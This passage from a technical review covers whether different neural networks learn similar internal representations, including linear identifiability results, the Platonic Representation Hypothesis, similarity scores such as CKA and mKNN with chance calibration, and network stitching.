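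For example, suppose the outputs are "dog", "wolf" and "car", with "car" as the reference, and M is 2. For one photograph, both networks give log-odds of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "wolf". If the first network's difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its embedding must be (3, 1). If the second network's are (1, 1) and (0, 1), its embedding (a, b) must satisfy a + b = 3 and b = 1, so it is (2, 1). The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) maps (2, 1) to (3, 1), and it also maps the second network's embedding of every other photograph to the first network's.

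We saw earlier that multiplying a layer's output by an invertible matrix doesn't change a network's predictions if the next layer undoes the multiplication. By the theorem, two networks with the same predictions can differ at the last hidden layer only by such a matrix.

### What the diversity condition rules out

L is invertible only if some M difference vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least M + 1 outputs. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. If we remove "wolf" from the example, the second network's representation of this photograph only has to satisfy a + b = 3, so (2, 1), (0, 3) and (100, −97) all give the same prediction. The solution can vary arbitrarily from one photograph to the next, and then no fixed matrix can relate the two networks' representations.

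An image classifier with 1,000 labels and 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer, a common size, has too few outputs to meet the condition. Language models have more than enough outputs. GPT-2, for example, can output about 50,000 different tokens and has far fewer dimensions.

Roeder and colleagues measured how closely real networks approach the ideal using canonical correlation, which finds the best-correlated linear combinations of two networks' activations and averages the correlations, so that 1 means a perfect linear relationship. In a simulation with 18 labels and M = 2, two networks with different random starts reached a correlation of nearly 1 after about 4,000 training steps. In a harder test, networks were trained to match a patch from the top half of a photograph with the right patch from the bottom half. The correlation rose during training and was higher with more data and with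 wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last hidden layer because its derivation doesn't apply to layers that feed into further nonlinear steps.

### Language models of different widths

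The four GPT-2 models have embeddings of different lengths, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) removed both the equal-length requirement and the diversity condition. Part of an embedding may have no effect on the predictions, as in the example without "wolf", where only the sum a + b matters. They show that two next-token predictors give the same probabilities exactly when the parts of their embeddings and unembeddings that do matter are related by suitable invertible linear maps. The rest of each embedding is unconstrained.

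Models that make the same predictions have the same effective complexity, which is the number of dimensions in the part that matters. Two models of different widths therefore cannot make identical predictions if both use their full width. If the GPT-2 models use their full widths, the correlation between them must come from predictions that are only approximately equal.

*All or None* then examines which linear structures must carry over from one model to another. Suppose a linear probe on a text's embedding can predict how the model would answer if the question "Is the text written in English?" were appended. If the probe works because appending the question multiplies the relevant part of the embedding by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed shift, then such a probe works in every model that makes the same predictions, or in none of them. This holds when the property involves only the parts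 of the embeddings that affect the output.

Parallel directions are a more familiar example. In many models, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is roughly parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that two such vectors are parallel, within the part of the space that matters, exactly when the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" in every context. This condition depends only on the model's predictions, so the vectors are parallel in the same sense in any model with the same predictions. The proof doesn't use the words' meanings, and four meaningless strings could also satisfy the condition.

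This supports treating some concepts as linear directions, since such a direction can follow from how a model predicts rather than from an arbitrary choice of coordinates. It doesn't explain why any model has the direction. It also doesn't determine the angles between non-parallel directions, because an invertible matrix can change them.

Researchers find more regularity than the theorem guarantees. They often see parallel vectors when they plot embeddings along the directions of greatest variation. If the unconstrained parts of the embeddings were large and irregular, they would dominate these plots and hide the pattern. So either these models at least approximately satisfy the diversity condition, or something about their architecture or training keeps the unconstrained parts small.

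Marconato and colleagues explain why real models cannot match the ideal exactly. Every model of this form gives some probability to every possible text, but many texts never occur. A model of fixed width may also be unable to represent the true distribution. The proof assumes that both models have the same list of tokens.

### Nearly equal predictions

Suppose two networks both give "cat" a probability of 0.998 for the same photograph. The first gives 0.0019 to "dog" and 0.0001 to "chair", and the second swaps these two values. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are, averages log(p/p′) over the outputs, weighted by p, where p and p′ are the first and second networks' probabilities for each output. Here it is only about 0.005, because "dog" and "chair" have hardly any weight. But the equations that determine the embedding use unweighted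 log-odds, and the log-odds of "dog" against "chair" are 2.9 in the first network and −2.9 in the second.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* In their construction, the unembeddings are vectors of equal length, one per label, and the embeddings of each label's inputs cluster around its vector. A second network has the same vectors with the labels shuffled among them, and each label's cluster moves to its new vector. Both networks therefore give every input the same most likely label. As the vectors get longer, both assign that label a probability closer to 1, so the KL divergence between their output distributions approaches zero. Lengthening the vectors doesn't move the clusters, and with a suitable shuffle no linear map turns one network's arrangement into the other's.

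In a numerical version, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the canonical correlation between the embeddings never exceeded 0.001. Two networks can therefore both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training score while their embeddings remain far from linearly related.

Nielsen and colleagues saw a milder form of this in networks that they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with embeddings limited to two dimensions. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one training run, and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. The two networks had almost the same error on new photographs (1.19 and 1.18) but a canonical correlation of only 0.55, so equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. However, the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, which is too large to show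 that real networks with nearly identical predictions can differ this much. The two-dimensional limit probably also exaggerates the effect, since each cluster has room for only a few neighbours.

To restore the guarantee, they define a distance that doesn't neglect unlikely outputs. For each output y, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, across inputs, of the log-odds of y against the reference. The main ingredient of the distance is

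SDₓ[ log p(y|x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y|x)/ψ′(y) ],

the standard deviation across inputs of the difference between the two networks' rescaled log-probabilities. The distance takes the largest such value over nearly all outputs, computes a matching quantity with inputs and outputs swapped, and adds small terms that make it a proper mathematical distance. They call it the log-likelihood variance distance. In the shuffled example it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence almost vanished.

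If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 is the value for unrelated representations. This is the first such bound that Nielsen and colleagues know of, but it is too loose to apply to real networks. For the smallest GPT-2, with M = 768, the bound rules something out only if ε is below about 0.00065. Even with M = 2, ε would have to be below 0.25, but the CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart.

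The distance still seems to be related to how similar networks' representations are, even where the bound is too loose to guarantee similarity. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to label points on a plane, and kept only those with over 90% accuracy. The wider networks were closer to one another by the new distance and had more similar representations. The narrow networks were accurate too, so good performance alone doesn't explain the difference, and something else about training must favour some solutions over others.

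### Three pressures on training

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough about either will form a model of that world.

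They argue that as networks learn more tasks, fewer representations can support all of them. Linear identifiability is a precise example, since every output adds an equation that the embedding must satisfy. In general, though, the representations that remain need not be more similar to each other. If training on more tasks reduces a thousand acceptable representations to ten, those ten may differ as much as the thousand did. The shuffled clusters of Nielsen and colleagues remain acceptable however low the training error gets.

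Greater capacity is supposed to help networks reach the same representation because a large network can represent more functions than a small one. If there is a single best representation, two large networks can both reach it, while two small ones may only reach different approximations of it. The experiments with wider networks fit this prediction. But the networks in each experiment had the same data and objective and a similar architecture, so the results don't show that capacity would bring together networks that differ in these respects. Large networks can also represent more bad or needlessly complicated solutions.

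Huh and colleagues' explanation relies on networks favouring simple solutions. Engineers often add penalties for complexity during training, and deep networks seem to favour simple fits even without them. If this preference gets stronger with size, as Huh and colleagues propose, large networks should find the same simple solution. This depends on what is simple for one architecture also being simple for another. If it isn't, the preference might only lead networks with similar architectures to the same solution.

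*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using a score called CKA that is 1 when two models have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training made the models less alike. The paper concludes that the remaining agreement comes from shared architecture and data statistics.

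That conclusion may go too far, because an untrained network may only be preserving similarities already present in its input, which is different from networks learning the same thing. The trained models also agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. This second finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that competence drives convergence.

### Similarity as co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also propose a specific endpoint for one family of networks. They imagine a world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each sensor or language records every event in its own way but loses no information, so no two events have the same record.

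A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations. Some are positive pairs, which occurred close together in time, and the others are negative pairs, which someone drew independently. The learner gives each observation a vector f and uses the dot product f(a)·f(b) as its estimate of the log-odds that a and b are a positive pair. If it learns perfectly, Bayes' rule gives

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c.

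The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The constant c depends on the ratio of positive to negative pairs in training.

Suppose the world has four equally common events, and we count which ones occur close together in 32 pairs:

| | Kettle | Cup | Bus | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
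| Kettle | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cup | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Bus | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Lorry | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the objects were paired at random, each cell would contain 2. Using base-2 logarithms, the PMI is therefore 1 for a kettle with another kettle, 0 for a kettle with a cup, and −1 for a kettle with a bus. If positive pairs are twice as common as negative ones in training, c is 1 and the dot products should be 2, 1 and 0. The vectors for kettle and cup are then 60° apart, as are those for bus and lorry, and each kitchen vector is perpendicular to each vehicle vector.

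Suppose another learner reads captions with exactly one word for each event. Its table contains the same numbers, so its vectors must have the same dot products. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ by at most a rotation or reflection. This result is stronger than linear identifiability because it also preserves angles and distances. It does so because a contrastive learner of this kind uses one function f for both members of a pair, so it has no separate unembedding that could undo a stretch.

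Vectors with the required dot products don't always exist. If positive and negative pairs were equally common in the example, c would be 0 and the dot products would have to be 1, 0 and −1. The sum of the four vectors would then have a squared length of −4, which is impossible. Huh and colleagues prove that some constant makes an exact solution possible if the world is smooth enough. They concede their condition is somewhat strict but don't think convergence requires an exact solution.

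"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests the idea on colours. It counts how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then places colours close together if they have high pointwise mutual information (PMI), meaning they occur together more often than chance would predict. It also arranges 20 colour words by the distances between them in two language models. The arrangements from photographs and from text both roughly match a standard map of how similar colours look to people. This is encouraging, because the photographs and the texts were unrelated. But colour is a favourable case, because it has only a few dimensions and most of its regions have names.

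### When words and pictures leave different things out

Real captions are less precise than those in the example. Suppose both buses and lorries are captioned "vehicle". The PMI between "kettle" and "cup" is still 0, and between "kettle" and "vehicle" it is −1, as it was for each kind of vehicle. The PMI of "vehicle" with itself is now log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58. The learner trained on pictures still has separate vectors for buses and lorries, while the one trained on captions has a single vector for both. Their representations match for kitchens and for how kitchens relate to traffic, but no translation can recover the difference between a bus and a lorry from the caption vectors, because the captions don't contain it.

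Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only when observations lose no information. A picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words may not capture what it is like to watch a total eclipse. They suggest that the information shared by two models' inputs and the capacity of each model limit how closely the models' representations can agree. As a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed descriptions of photographs to various lengths. Language models' representations of the longer descriptions agreed better with vision models' representations of the photographs, as this revised hypothesis predicts.

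The proof also requires events to occur together equally often in both kinds of data. Writers mention what they find worth mentioning, so two things that often appear together in photographs may rarely appear in the same sentence. The co-occurrence rates in text and photographs would then differ even if the language had a word for every event.

Huh and colleagues add that systems built for a single purpose may never converge, since they can rely on shortcuts that don't help with other tasks. They also point out that AI researchers tend to aim for human-like systems and to use methods that suit the available hardware. These tendencies could make models more alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

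### What the networks would be converging to

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues' hypothesis has no clear endpoint. They describe the target in terms of the probability distribution over events, but a distribution is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The PMI argument partly answers this objection by specifying a table of similarities, but only for contrastive learners. A next-token predictor fits dot products between contexts and tokens, and these don't directly determine the dot products between two contexts.

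*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis in terms of a single latent space and separate generators that each produce one kind of data from it. Networks converge if they learn to invert their generators, up to an allowed set of transformations. Methods that align whole representations typically allow shifts, rescalings and rotations. Methods based on dictionaries, such as SAEs, assume instead that only a few of the shared latents are active at a time. Choosing between directions and sparse features as candidate concepts therefore partly means choosing what to assume about the world that generated the data.

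Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't establish what their shared representations are about. Philosophers call one version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If an internal state is active for horses and for cows at dusk, it might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow at dusk". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on correlation can't distinguish these possibilities, and so can't show that networks are converging on reality. It suggests examining how a network uses its representations in tasks.

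If the PMI argument is right, all similarities should match, up to a constant. Most of Huh and colleagues' evidence concerns a weaker claim, that each item has the same nearest neighbours in two models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that similarity rises with performance only when it is measured in this way. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that, after a correction for chance, agreement on local neighbourhoods remains but most of the convergence in overall geometry disappears. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can make this convergence disappear when researchers apply it to the best score over many pairs of layers. They consider it an open question whether networks converge in their overall geometry.

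## Comparing the geometry of representations across models

Whether networks converge in their overall geometry or only in their neighbourhoods depends partly on how researchers measure similarity. They use several scores, which can differ widely for the same two networks. Each score compares two tables of activations, X and Y, which have one row for each of n inputs but can have different numbers of columns. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers use captioned photographs, so that each row of X comes from a photograph and the same row of Y from its caption.

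### Four scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses only the distances between items. We list the distances between all pairs of items in the first network, do the same for the second, and calculate

RSA = ρ(distances in X, distances in Y).

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the pairs are in the same order in both lists and −1 if the orders are opposite. For the dog, wolf and car from the first section, the pairs from nearest to farthest are wolf–car, dog–wolf and dog–car in the first network, and dog–car, wolf–car and dog–wolf in the second. This gives an RSA of −0.5.

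Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead. We first subtract each column's average from that column. Linear CKA is then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when pairs of items with a large dot product in one network also have a large one in the other. The directions along which activations vary most dominate the result. For the dog, wolf and car, CKA is 0.30.

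Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the method that Roeder and colleagues used on GPT-2. It averages the correlations between the best-matched combinations of columns from X and Y, each pair uncorrelated with the ones before:

CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρᵣ) / r.

An exact linear map connects the two networks in our example, so their CCA is 1. But it would also be 1 for any two sets of three points in a plane, as long as neither set lies on a line. Two variants reduce this problem. SVCCA discards directions with little variation before applying CCA, and PWCCA gives more weight to correlations whose directions account for more of the original activations.

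Finally, mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) uses only which items are close to which. If N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the sets of the k items nearest to item i in the two networks, then

mKNN = average over i of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k,

or the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common. Suppose a vision model and a language model each arrange six items along a line:

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Car | Bus | Lorry |
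|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in vision model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Position in language model | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| Nearest item in vision model | wolf | dog | wolf | bus | lorry | bus |
| Nearest item in language model | cat | dog | dog | bus | lorry | bus |

With k = 1, the wolf, car, bus and lorry each have the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the dog and cat do not, so mKNN is 4/6, or 0.67. With k = 2, each animal's neighbours in both models are the other two animals, and each vehicle's are the other two vehicles, so mKNN is 1. A larger k therefore makes the test coarser.

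The four scores ignore different things:

| Score | Based on | Unaffected by | Dog, wolf and car |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Order of all distances | Rotation, uniform scaling, anything else that keeps distances in order | −0.5 |
| Linear CKA | Dot products | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.30 |
| CCA | Best-correlated combinations | Any invertible matrix | 1 |
| mKNN (k = 1) | Nearest items | Anything that keeps each item's nearest neighbour | 0.33 |

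For every photograph, the two networks in the last column give the same dog score, so low geometric similarity doesn't show that two networks have learned different things.

### The 2024 measurements

The current debate began with two measurements by Huh and colleagues. In the first, they used mKNN on photographs of places to compare 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets. They grouped the models by performance on a standard set of visual tasks, then measured similarity within each group. The best models had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more.

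The second measurement compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Language models were rated by the average number of bits they need to encode each byte of ordinary web text, where fewer is better. The better a language model's rating, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with language models. CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, agreed with language models more than models trained on images alone did, but this agreement fell after further training to classify images.

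Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. Huh and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis, since a more accurate model of the world should be more useful. But larger language models tend to be better at everything, so the correlation could arise even if agreement with a vision model doesn't improve performance.

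The scores themselves were low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reran the test with DINOv2 and a language model of three billion parameters, and got an mKNN of 0.135 with k = 10. This means that a photograph and its caption shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, which is well above the chance level of about 0.01 mKNN but far from a shared representation. The case for convergence therefore rests on the upward trend, so we need to know whether larger models score higher for some reason other than convergence.

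### Why larger models score higher by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two things that can raise similarity scores between unrelated networks. One is width, the number of neurons in a layer. Suppose X and Y contain independent random numbers. If both layers have d neurons, XᵀY has d² entries, and each will differ slightly from zero by chance. For columns with a variance of 1, the squares of the entries of XᵀY/(n − 1) add up to d²/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items. Putting this into the formula for CKA gives a chance level of about d/(d + n). With 1,024 items, two unrelated layers would have a CKA of about 0.5 if each had 1,024 neurons, and about 0.8 if each had 4,096.

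The geometric reason is that random points in a space with many more dimensions than points are nearly perpendicular to one another, so any two such sets have almost the same table of dot products. The same thing happens when two unrelated random networks process the same inputs, which may help explain how untrained language models could reach the high CKA mentioned earlier.

The chance level of mKNN doesn't depend on width. If each network's k neighbours are chosen at random from the other n − 1 items, the two sets share k²/(n − 1) items on average, so the expected score is k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and 1,024 items, that is 0.0098.

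Another problem is that nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best score. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best score tends to be by chance. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers resemble one another, but deeper models still have an advantage because they have more layers to compare.

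To correct for both effects, one can shuffle the captions so that each photograph gets a random one, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. Each shuffle must be the same for all layers. After 500 shuffles there are 501 scores, counting the real one. The threshold t is the 476th lowest, so that unrelated networks would exceed it at most 5% of the time. If s is the real score, the calibrated score is

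max(0, (s − t) / (1 − t)).

For example, a small model with a CKA of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 has a calibrated score of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A wider model with a CKA of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.625 has the same calibrated score, 0.075/0.375 = 0.2, so its apparent improvement is due entirely to the higher threshold.

The paper applied this correction to 204 pairs of models, combining 12 language models with 17 vision models, on the same 1,024 images and captions. For each score, it then calculated the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability:

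| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes score measures the distance that remains between two sets of points after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. Calibrating it takes a lot of computation, so it was calculated only for pairs that included a DINOv2 model. The upward trend in SVCCA also disappeared.

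Calibration removed most of the growth in global similarity, but all 204 pairs still had more similarity than chance would produce, by both global and neighbour-based scores. Shi and colleagues think the correction may also remove real convergence when researchers apply it to the best of many layer pairs. RSA would be a useful check on global trends because its chance level stays near zero at any width.

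The paper concludes that networks agree increasingly on which items are neighbours, but not on how close they are. The conclusion about closeness rests on a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two items. With σ = 0.1, the calibrated scores were about zero. But at that setting, two items only half a unit apart have a similarity of about 0.000004. If nearly every pair of different items has a similarity of practically zero, there is little to compare, so the low scores are weak evidence that the networks disagree about distances.

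### Relations and distances

CKA and mKNN are also hard to compare because they differ in two ways. CKA is a global score based on numerical values, while mKNN is a local score based only on which items are related. If a trend appears in one and not in the other, either difference could be responsible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two differences by constructing all four combinations: local relations, local distances, global relations and global distances.

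For global relations they use the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. To build it, we go through the possible links from shortest to longest and add each one unless its two ends are already connected. The result always has n − 1 links. If T₁ and T₂ are the trees for the two networks, the spanning-tree overlap is

|T₁ ∩ T₂| / (n − 1).

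In the example with six items, the vision model's tree links dog–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–car, car–bus and bus–lorry. The language model's tree has dog–cat instead of wolf–cat and is otherwise the same, so the overlap is 4/5. The lengths of the links don't affect the overlap, so the car–bus link counts in full even though car and bus are twice as far apart in the language model.

To bring in distances, You and colleagues keep the same links or neighbours and give each shared one a weight of

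w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances between the two items in the two networks. They first divide each network's distances by its own 90th percentile, so that overall scale doesn't matter. The parameter τ controls strictness. If it is very large, every shared neighbour counts fully and the score is ordinary mKNN. If it is small, a slight mismatch is enough to reduce the weight to almost nothing.

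They tested the same 204 combinations of models and calibrated every score. Without distances, all 204 pairs were above chance on both mKNN and spanning-tree overlap. Both scores generally rose with model size, and across pairs they had a rank correlation of 0.968. Adding distances reduced the local and global scores by similar amounts:

| τ | Weight if distances differ by 10% | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
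|---|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores must fall as τ gets smaller, whatever the networks are like, as You and colleagues acknowledge. At τ = 1, 85.6% of the local score remained, which even suggests rough agreement. If every shared neighbour had the same mismatch, that mismatch would be about 17%. It would help to know how far the scores of two vision models fall under the same test, since even very similar networks would probably disagree by more than the roughly 1% that τ = 0.01 allows.

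A better reason to think that distances converge less is that scores also rose less with model size as the distance requirement became stricter. This happened at both scales, and for the sizes of both the language model and the vision model. It also happened when You and colleagues used a distance measure that adapts to the local spread of the points, and when they compared videos with text. A stricter requirement lowers every pair's score, but that alone wouldn't explain why larger models lose their advantage.

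Differences between local and global scores appeared only at the strictest settings. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of the pairs were still above chance locally, compared with 40.2% globally. Shuffling the captions removes most shared neighbours, so a real pair can beat the shuffled ones locally mainly because it has more neighbours in common. The local result therefore doesn't mean that most networks agree on local distances to within a hundredth of a percent.

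The claim that relations converge globally also needs qualifying. The spanning tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, because the item has no other links when we reach that one. A link can join at most two items to their nearest neighbours, so at least n/2 of the tree's n − 1 links are of this kind. More than half of the supposedly global structure is therefore local, which probably explains some of the very high correlation with mKNN. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure. Their result does show that networks share more than ten-item neighbourhoods, since the remaining links connect separate groups, but it doesn't establish how many of these longer links the networks share.

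### What happens with more photographs

All these results come from about a thousand images. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a sports car photograph may be just another vehicle, and the same goes for its caption. The two models then agree because the collection contains no closer match. With a million images, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest neighbour in a language model might be a caption about the same make of car. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they come from different image-caption pairs, so the models would disagree.

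Koepke and colleagues tested this by looking for the neighbours of the original 1,024 images in much larger collections. When the collection grew from 1,024 to a million images, the average similarity to the nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for images in DINOv2, and from 0.50 to 0.76 for captions in the language model. With 15 million images, mKNN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1. These scores are still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for k = 10, but they mean that a photograph and its caption share almost none of their closest neighbours. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

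A harder test would lower any two models' scores to some extent, so the researchers also ran it on pairs of models of the same kind. For two sizes of the same language model, mKNN with k = 1 stayed around 0.6 up to a million images. For two sizes of DINOv2, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. These scores fell by at most a factor of two, while the score between vision and language fell by a factor of about 50. So models that receive the same kind of input can agree on fine detail even in a large collection.

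When Koepke and colleagues kept k at one hundredth of the collection as it grew, agreement between vision and language was stable. The original test had used about the same proportion, ten neighbours out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that what *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calls local similarity is agreement on broad categories. The example with six items shows the same pattern, since the models agree perfectly on animals and vehicles but not on which animal is nearest to the dog. The same limitation applies to the spanning-tree results, which come from the same 1,024 images. Most of a tree's links join nearest neighbours, so the overlap would probably fall in a larger collection too.

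Whether better language models agree more with vision models also depends on how coarse the comparison is. In the collection of a million images, better language models agreed more with DINOv2 when k was one hundredth of the total, but not when k was 10. Koepke and colleagues then returned to the original 1,024 images and tested 55 language models, including newer ones than those in the 2024 study. When ability was measured by tests of science questions, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the newer models did not follow the old trend. The old trend line predicted their agreement with vision less accurately than their average agreement did. On two measures closer to predicting ordinary text, the trend partly continued. In each comparison only the language models improved, and a fixed vision model may limit how much agreement is possible. Still, agreement levelled off with all four sizes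 of DINOv2, including the largest.

Another complication is that one photograph can have many good captions, and one caption can fit many photographs. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text. As they added more captions or images, mKNN fell. This can happen when an image's nearest neighbour is another image with the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour belongs to a different image. They treat the drop as a fault in the score, because it would happen even if the models hadn't changed. A version that adjusts the number of neighbours to the density of points around each item stayed stable.

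### Missing information or different organisation

Koepke and colleagues tested whether agreement on detail is low because captions leave things out. They used a separate AI model to write captions of up to about 500 words for photographs in 1,000 classes, then compared vision-language agreement with the agreement between two vision models. Longer captions improved agreement, as they had in the preliminary test by Huh and colleagues, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, RSA was 51–58% of the level for two vision models, while CKA was 83–92% of it. CKA is higher because it mainly reflects a few directions of greatest variation. With only the top three directions, RSA between vision and language was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Two vision models didn't lose agreement in this way, so the extra directions contain structure that vision models share with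 each other but not with language models.

They interpret this to mean that both kinds of model represent fine detail consistently but organise it differently. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or Umwelt, which overlaps only partly with those of other species. For example, a tick and a bat can share a forest without noticing the same things in it.

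The levelling-off makes missing information a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out. Even 500 words can't describe the texture of every leaf, and caption writers, human or artificial, tend to leave out the same sorts of things however much they write. The figures also don't fit neatly with the claim that agreement is worst for fine detail. Within single classes, RSA between vision and language models was 77–85% of the RSA between two vision models. Between class averages, it was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. On this measure, then, vision and language models agree about as well on similarities within a class as on similarities between classes. The low overall figure must come partly from how distances within classes compare with distances between them, such as whether two unusual dogs are further apart than a typical dog and a typical wolf.

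The evidence that models' representations agree in coarse structure is strong, because the agreement holds after calibration, in larger collections and across different models. There is also good evidence that models of the same kind agree in fine detail, and that vision and language models agree much less at that level. These findings fall well short of showing that all sufficiently capable models are converging on one geometry.

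### What a shared pattern is about

Suppose most wolves in a set of training photographs stand in snow, and two networks place pictures of wolves near pictures of huskies in snow. The wolf pictures would have matching neighbours in both networks whether each network had learned to recognise wolves or snow. This is a case of the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises against the hypothesis.

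One answer from philosophy is that what a state represents depends on its function. On this view, a state in a frog's brain represents flies because it evolved to help frogs catch them. Donald Davidson's Swampman is a problem for this answer. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a living person. The copy has no evolutionary history, so on this view its thoughts would not be about anything. Neural networks have no evolutionary history either. The paper prefers Nicholas Shea's view that states can also acquire functions through learning, if they come to contribute reliably to successful behaviour. A trained network could then represent wolves, so the paper recommends studying how networks use their activations.

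This is a good objection to the claim that networks are converging on reality. It has less force against the more modest claim that they are converging on similar statistical models of their data, which the paper accepts as a possible reading of the hypothesis. The objection also doesn't count against interoperability, because we can match a concept in one network to a concept in another without knowing whether either represents wolves or snow. It matters when someone assumes that the matched concept means "wolf", because both networks may fail on a wolf in the desert.

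The paper also points to the inflated scores of large models as a sign that the problem has practical consequences. But chance agreement is a different problem from uncertainty about what a representation encodes. Shuffling the captions corrects for chance agreement, but a match based on snow would survive any test of this kind because snow really does appear with the wolves. Finding out whether the network represents wolves or snow would require pictures of wolves without snow, or changing the activations and observing what the network does.

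## Translating representations and interventions between models

Moving a representation or intervention from one network into another and checking whether it still works is a more demanding test than computing a similarity score. Researchers have done this with the activations for a photograph, the vector for a whole text, and directions that make a model write more cheerfully. Each transfer requires a translation between the two networks' coordinates, and what we can conclude from a success depends mostly on how the researchers obtained that translation.

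### Stitching two networks together

Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and in 2021 Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used it to compare networks with the same architecture but different random starts or different training. It works like this:

1. Train two networks, a sender and a receiver, and choose a layer at which to join them.
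2. Keep the sender up to that layer and the receiver after it, and freeze the weights of both parts.
3. Put a small map between them, usually a linear one, and train only this map until the combined network does the task as well as it can.
4. Compare the combined network's accuracy on new inputs with the receiver's own accuracy.

In the example of the dog, wolf and car, the first network produces activations h and the second needs Ah as input. A stitch that learns the matrix A turns the dog's activations from (3, 1) into (7, 4), and the second network then gives the correct score of 5. Researchers keep the stitch simple because a powerful one could solve the task by itself. For image networks, Bansal and colleagues used a stitch that applies the same matrix at every position in the image.

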